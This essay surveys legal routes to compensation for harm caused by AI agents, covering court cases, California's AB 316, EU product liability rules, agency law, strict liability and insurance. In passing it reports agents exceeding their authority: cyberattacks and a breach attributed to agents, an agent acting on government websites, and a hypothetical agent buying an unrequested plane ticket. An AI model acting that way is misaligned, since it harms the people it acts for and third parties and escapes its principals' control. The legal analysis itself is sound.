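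Even victims who are willing to sue may be unable to prove their case. In the earlier example of 100 companies using a biased hiring agent, about 400 of the 18,400 rejected applicants lost a job to the bias, but nobody knows which ones. The chance that any given applicant was one of them is about 2%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than false, so if each applicant had to prove an individual loss, all 18,400 would fail.

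The law has found partial ways around this problem. Discrimination law in many countries accepts statistics about a whole group as evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims by women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A court might treat companies that supply similar agents in the same way. But the women in *Sindell* knew they had been injured, while a household with a slightly overpriced insurance policy does not know it has been harmed.

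Victims also need to identify someone to sue. The operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous, and even a well-known company can be slow to realise that its own agent caused the harm. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

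An operator with $100,000 cannot lose much more than that, whatever a court orders, so it would see a $1 million precaution as wasteful even if every victim were certain to sue. Companies can also fail before claims are settled. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, mentions that the chatbot company Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy. Delayed harm increases this risk, since a start-up whose agent skips a boiler inspection today may no longer exist when the boiler fails in three years.

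### Can a company blame its AI?

The best-known ruling on this question concerns a chatbot that gave advice but took no action. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site gave the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused him a refund.

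In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

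Moffatt was unusually well placed to win. The loss was hundreds of dollars, the refused refund made it obvious, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Even so, the decision came 15 months after the first refund request, and it compensated only Moffatt, although the chatbot may have misled other passengers. The decision also did not come from a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges.

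California has since put a related principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The concern behind the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), is that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers did not foresee, and courts may struggle to apply legal tests that depend on foreseeing harm.

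AB 316 doesn't remove that difficulty. A company may still argue that its agent did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition will rarely matter for diffuse harm, because a company needs a defence only after somebody has noticed the harm and sued.

### What Europe's new product rules cover

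The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as do companies that sell someone else's agent under their own name. Neither can use a contract to escape liability to victims.

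Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. Courts may have to decide when an update changes an old agent enough to make it a new product.

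Several provisions could help people harmed by agents. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include activity logs. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions.

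The preamble published by the Council of the European Union adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. It also says courts should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts extend this to copies of an agent, proof from one case could help thousands of other victims. Organisations may also bring claims on behalf of several people where the law allows it.

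The main limit is the kind of damage that counts. Applied to some of the earlier examples, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A maintenance agent skips an inspection, and the boiler later injures a tenant | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused the injury |
| An agent corrupts a family's private files | Yes, though there may be no loss if a free backup exists |
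| An agent corrupts a charity's accounting ledger | No, because people use the data for work |
| An agent overpays for a household's insurance | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring agent undervalues one group of applicants | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

National laws may still provide a remedy for the last three. The Directive is more useful for delayed harm, but victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their rights normally end ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

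Financial losses may instead depend on what banks and their customers have agreed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The bank also blocks outside agents from its customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Bank of America has told customers that they could be responsible for what an agent that has their login details does, subject to consumer protection law (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). These policies may discourage people from sharing passwords, but they leave customers with the losses.

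### The law the EU dropped and the powers it gained

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in some claims under national law, including claims for kinds of harm that the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force.

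The EU's AI Act relies on regulators instead of lawsuits. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on developers of general-purpose models, which power most agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, says the Commission's powers range from demanding information to imposing fines. About three weeks after the powers took effect, the Commission sent its first requests for information.

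Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine for these developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even a 1 in 500 chance of a fine that large would justify spending €1 million to avoid it. But the Commission can impose this fine only for breaches of the Act, such as ignoring a request for information. A model developer could meet all its obligations under the Act while an agent built on its model overcharged a million households.

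After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had acted on government websites, the White House ordered leading AI companies to reveal any similar incidents they knew of and help the affected organisations repair the damage, Kahn reports. Victims would not have to sue, but the order covers only incidents that a company has already found.

### Who should answer for an agent?

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party involved can blame the others. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted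 on a human's consent.

Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and would not let an AI system be the only accountable party. Someone would then have to take the blame, but the rule would not reveal who is behind an anonymous agent. It could also, as they recognise, penalise someone who had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. The rule covers only direct harm. They discuss job losses and correlated failures separately, as indirect impacts that a focus on individual harms may not address.

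Another proposal borrows from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. Much of what they do within their authority binds the person they act for, called the principal, and they owe the principal loyalty. A broker who secretly takes commission from an insurer may have to hand it over even if the client cannot prove a loss. A similar duty on companies that supply AI agents could work well against some diffuse harms, because the commission would appear in one company's accounts even if the losses were spread over a million households.

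Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, because the agents are software and should not be managed through incentives and penalties as people are. They instead use the law as a guide to what designers should prevent. For example, the interfaces through which an agent reaches other services can limit its authority. They also find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty and recommend that developers build one into model training. Their objection is weaker if the legal duty falls on the supplier, since companies respond to penalties. A harder problem is that many biases involve no disloyalty. For example, an agent may always accept the first quote even though its supplier earns nothing from this.

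Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for any injuries the tiger causes. Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits an existing category in American law, ultrahazardous activities, because it creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

Recent cyberattacks by agents have increased interest in such ideas. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

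Strict liability would help a hacked company more than the victims of a diffuse harm. In the billing example, the 2,000 people who claimed might win more easily, but the other 998,000 would still not claim. Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might lead AI companies to take over their customers' lines of business. A volunteer who publishes a free model earns no income from it that could cover harm caused by strangers who use it. The EU's Directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, but holds a company liable if it builds such software into a product. The exemption protects volunteers, but someone harmed by a hobbyist's abandoned agent may have no manufacturer to sue.

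### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims are compensated even when the operator can't pay. Most countries require it for cars. An insurer can also encourage care by charging careless operators more or refusing to cover them. Shavit and colleagues mention a more radical proposal from legal scholarship to make agents legal persons and require them to carry insurance.

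However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, not on all the harm an agent does. In the billing example, they would expect $40,000 in claims. If they added 50% for expenses and profit, the premium would be $60,000, and they would have no reason to require checks costing $1 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little about diffuse harm unless group actions or other reforms first made someone pay for more of it.

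Insurers have begun both to exclude AI risks and to sell cover for them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Its example at launch was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A policy based on declining performance might never pay out for an AI purchasing agent that had overpaid slightly since its first day.

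Ordinary policy terms can also leave slow harm uncovered. Suppose the company in the billing example has a policy with a $10,000 excess, the part of each claim that it must pay itself. The insurer pays nothing if it treats the 2,000 claims separately, but $30,000 if it treats them as one event. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so if a company closes before the boiler fails, there may be no insurance to cover the claim.

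A bond is a larger version of the refundable clean-up deposit discussed earlier. At an interest rate of 8%, tying up $1 million costs $80,000 a year, which a large company would hardly notice but a start-up might be unable to afford. A bond also works only if someone discovers the harm before the operator gets the money back.

A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody knows who the operator is. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on motor insurers, has long compensated victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar levy on companies that host or sell agents could help people harmed by orphaned agents. The EU's Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims of defective products when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

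The main drawback of a flat levy is that it costs careful and careless companies the same, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Companies whose agents caused more claims could pay more, but the fund would first have to trace the agents responsible. The fund would also miss people who never notice their losses, unless it used pooled records to find them and pay them automatically.

### What the courts have yet to decide

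Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The lawsuit may help clarify when a developer must pay for what its agents do. But it concerns acute harm, so it may do little to clarify how a million people could recover $20 each.

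American courts have ruled on punitive damages, arbitration and market shares, but none of those cases involved AI. Courts have had less than a year to interpret AB 316, and the EU's new product rules have not yet taken effect. Compulsory insurance and compensation funds have long been used for cars. The case for using them with AI agents still rests on argument, as does the case for OpenAI's principle of one accountable party.

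Europe at least plans to collect evidence. Member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments in cases under the Directive, and the Commission must gather them in a public database. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must also report on the law's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get product liability insurance.
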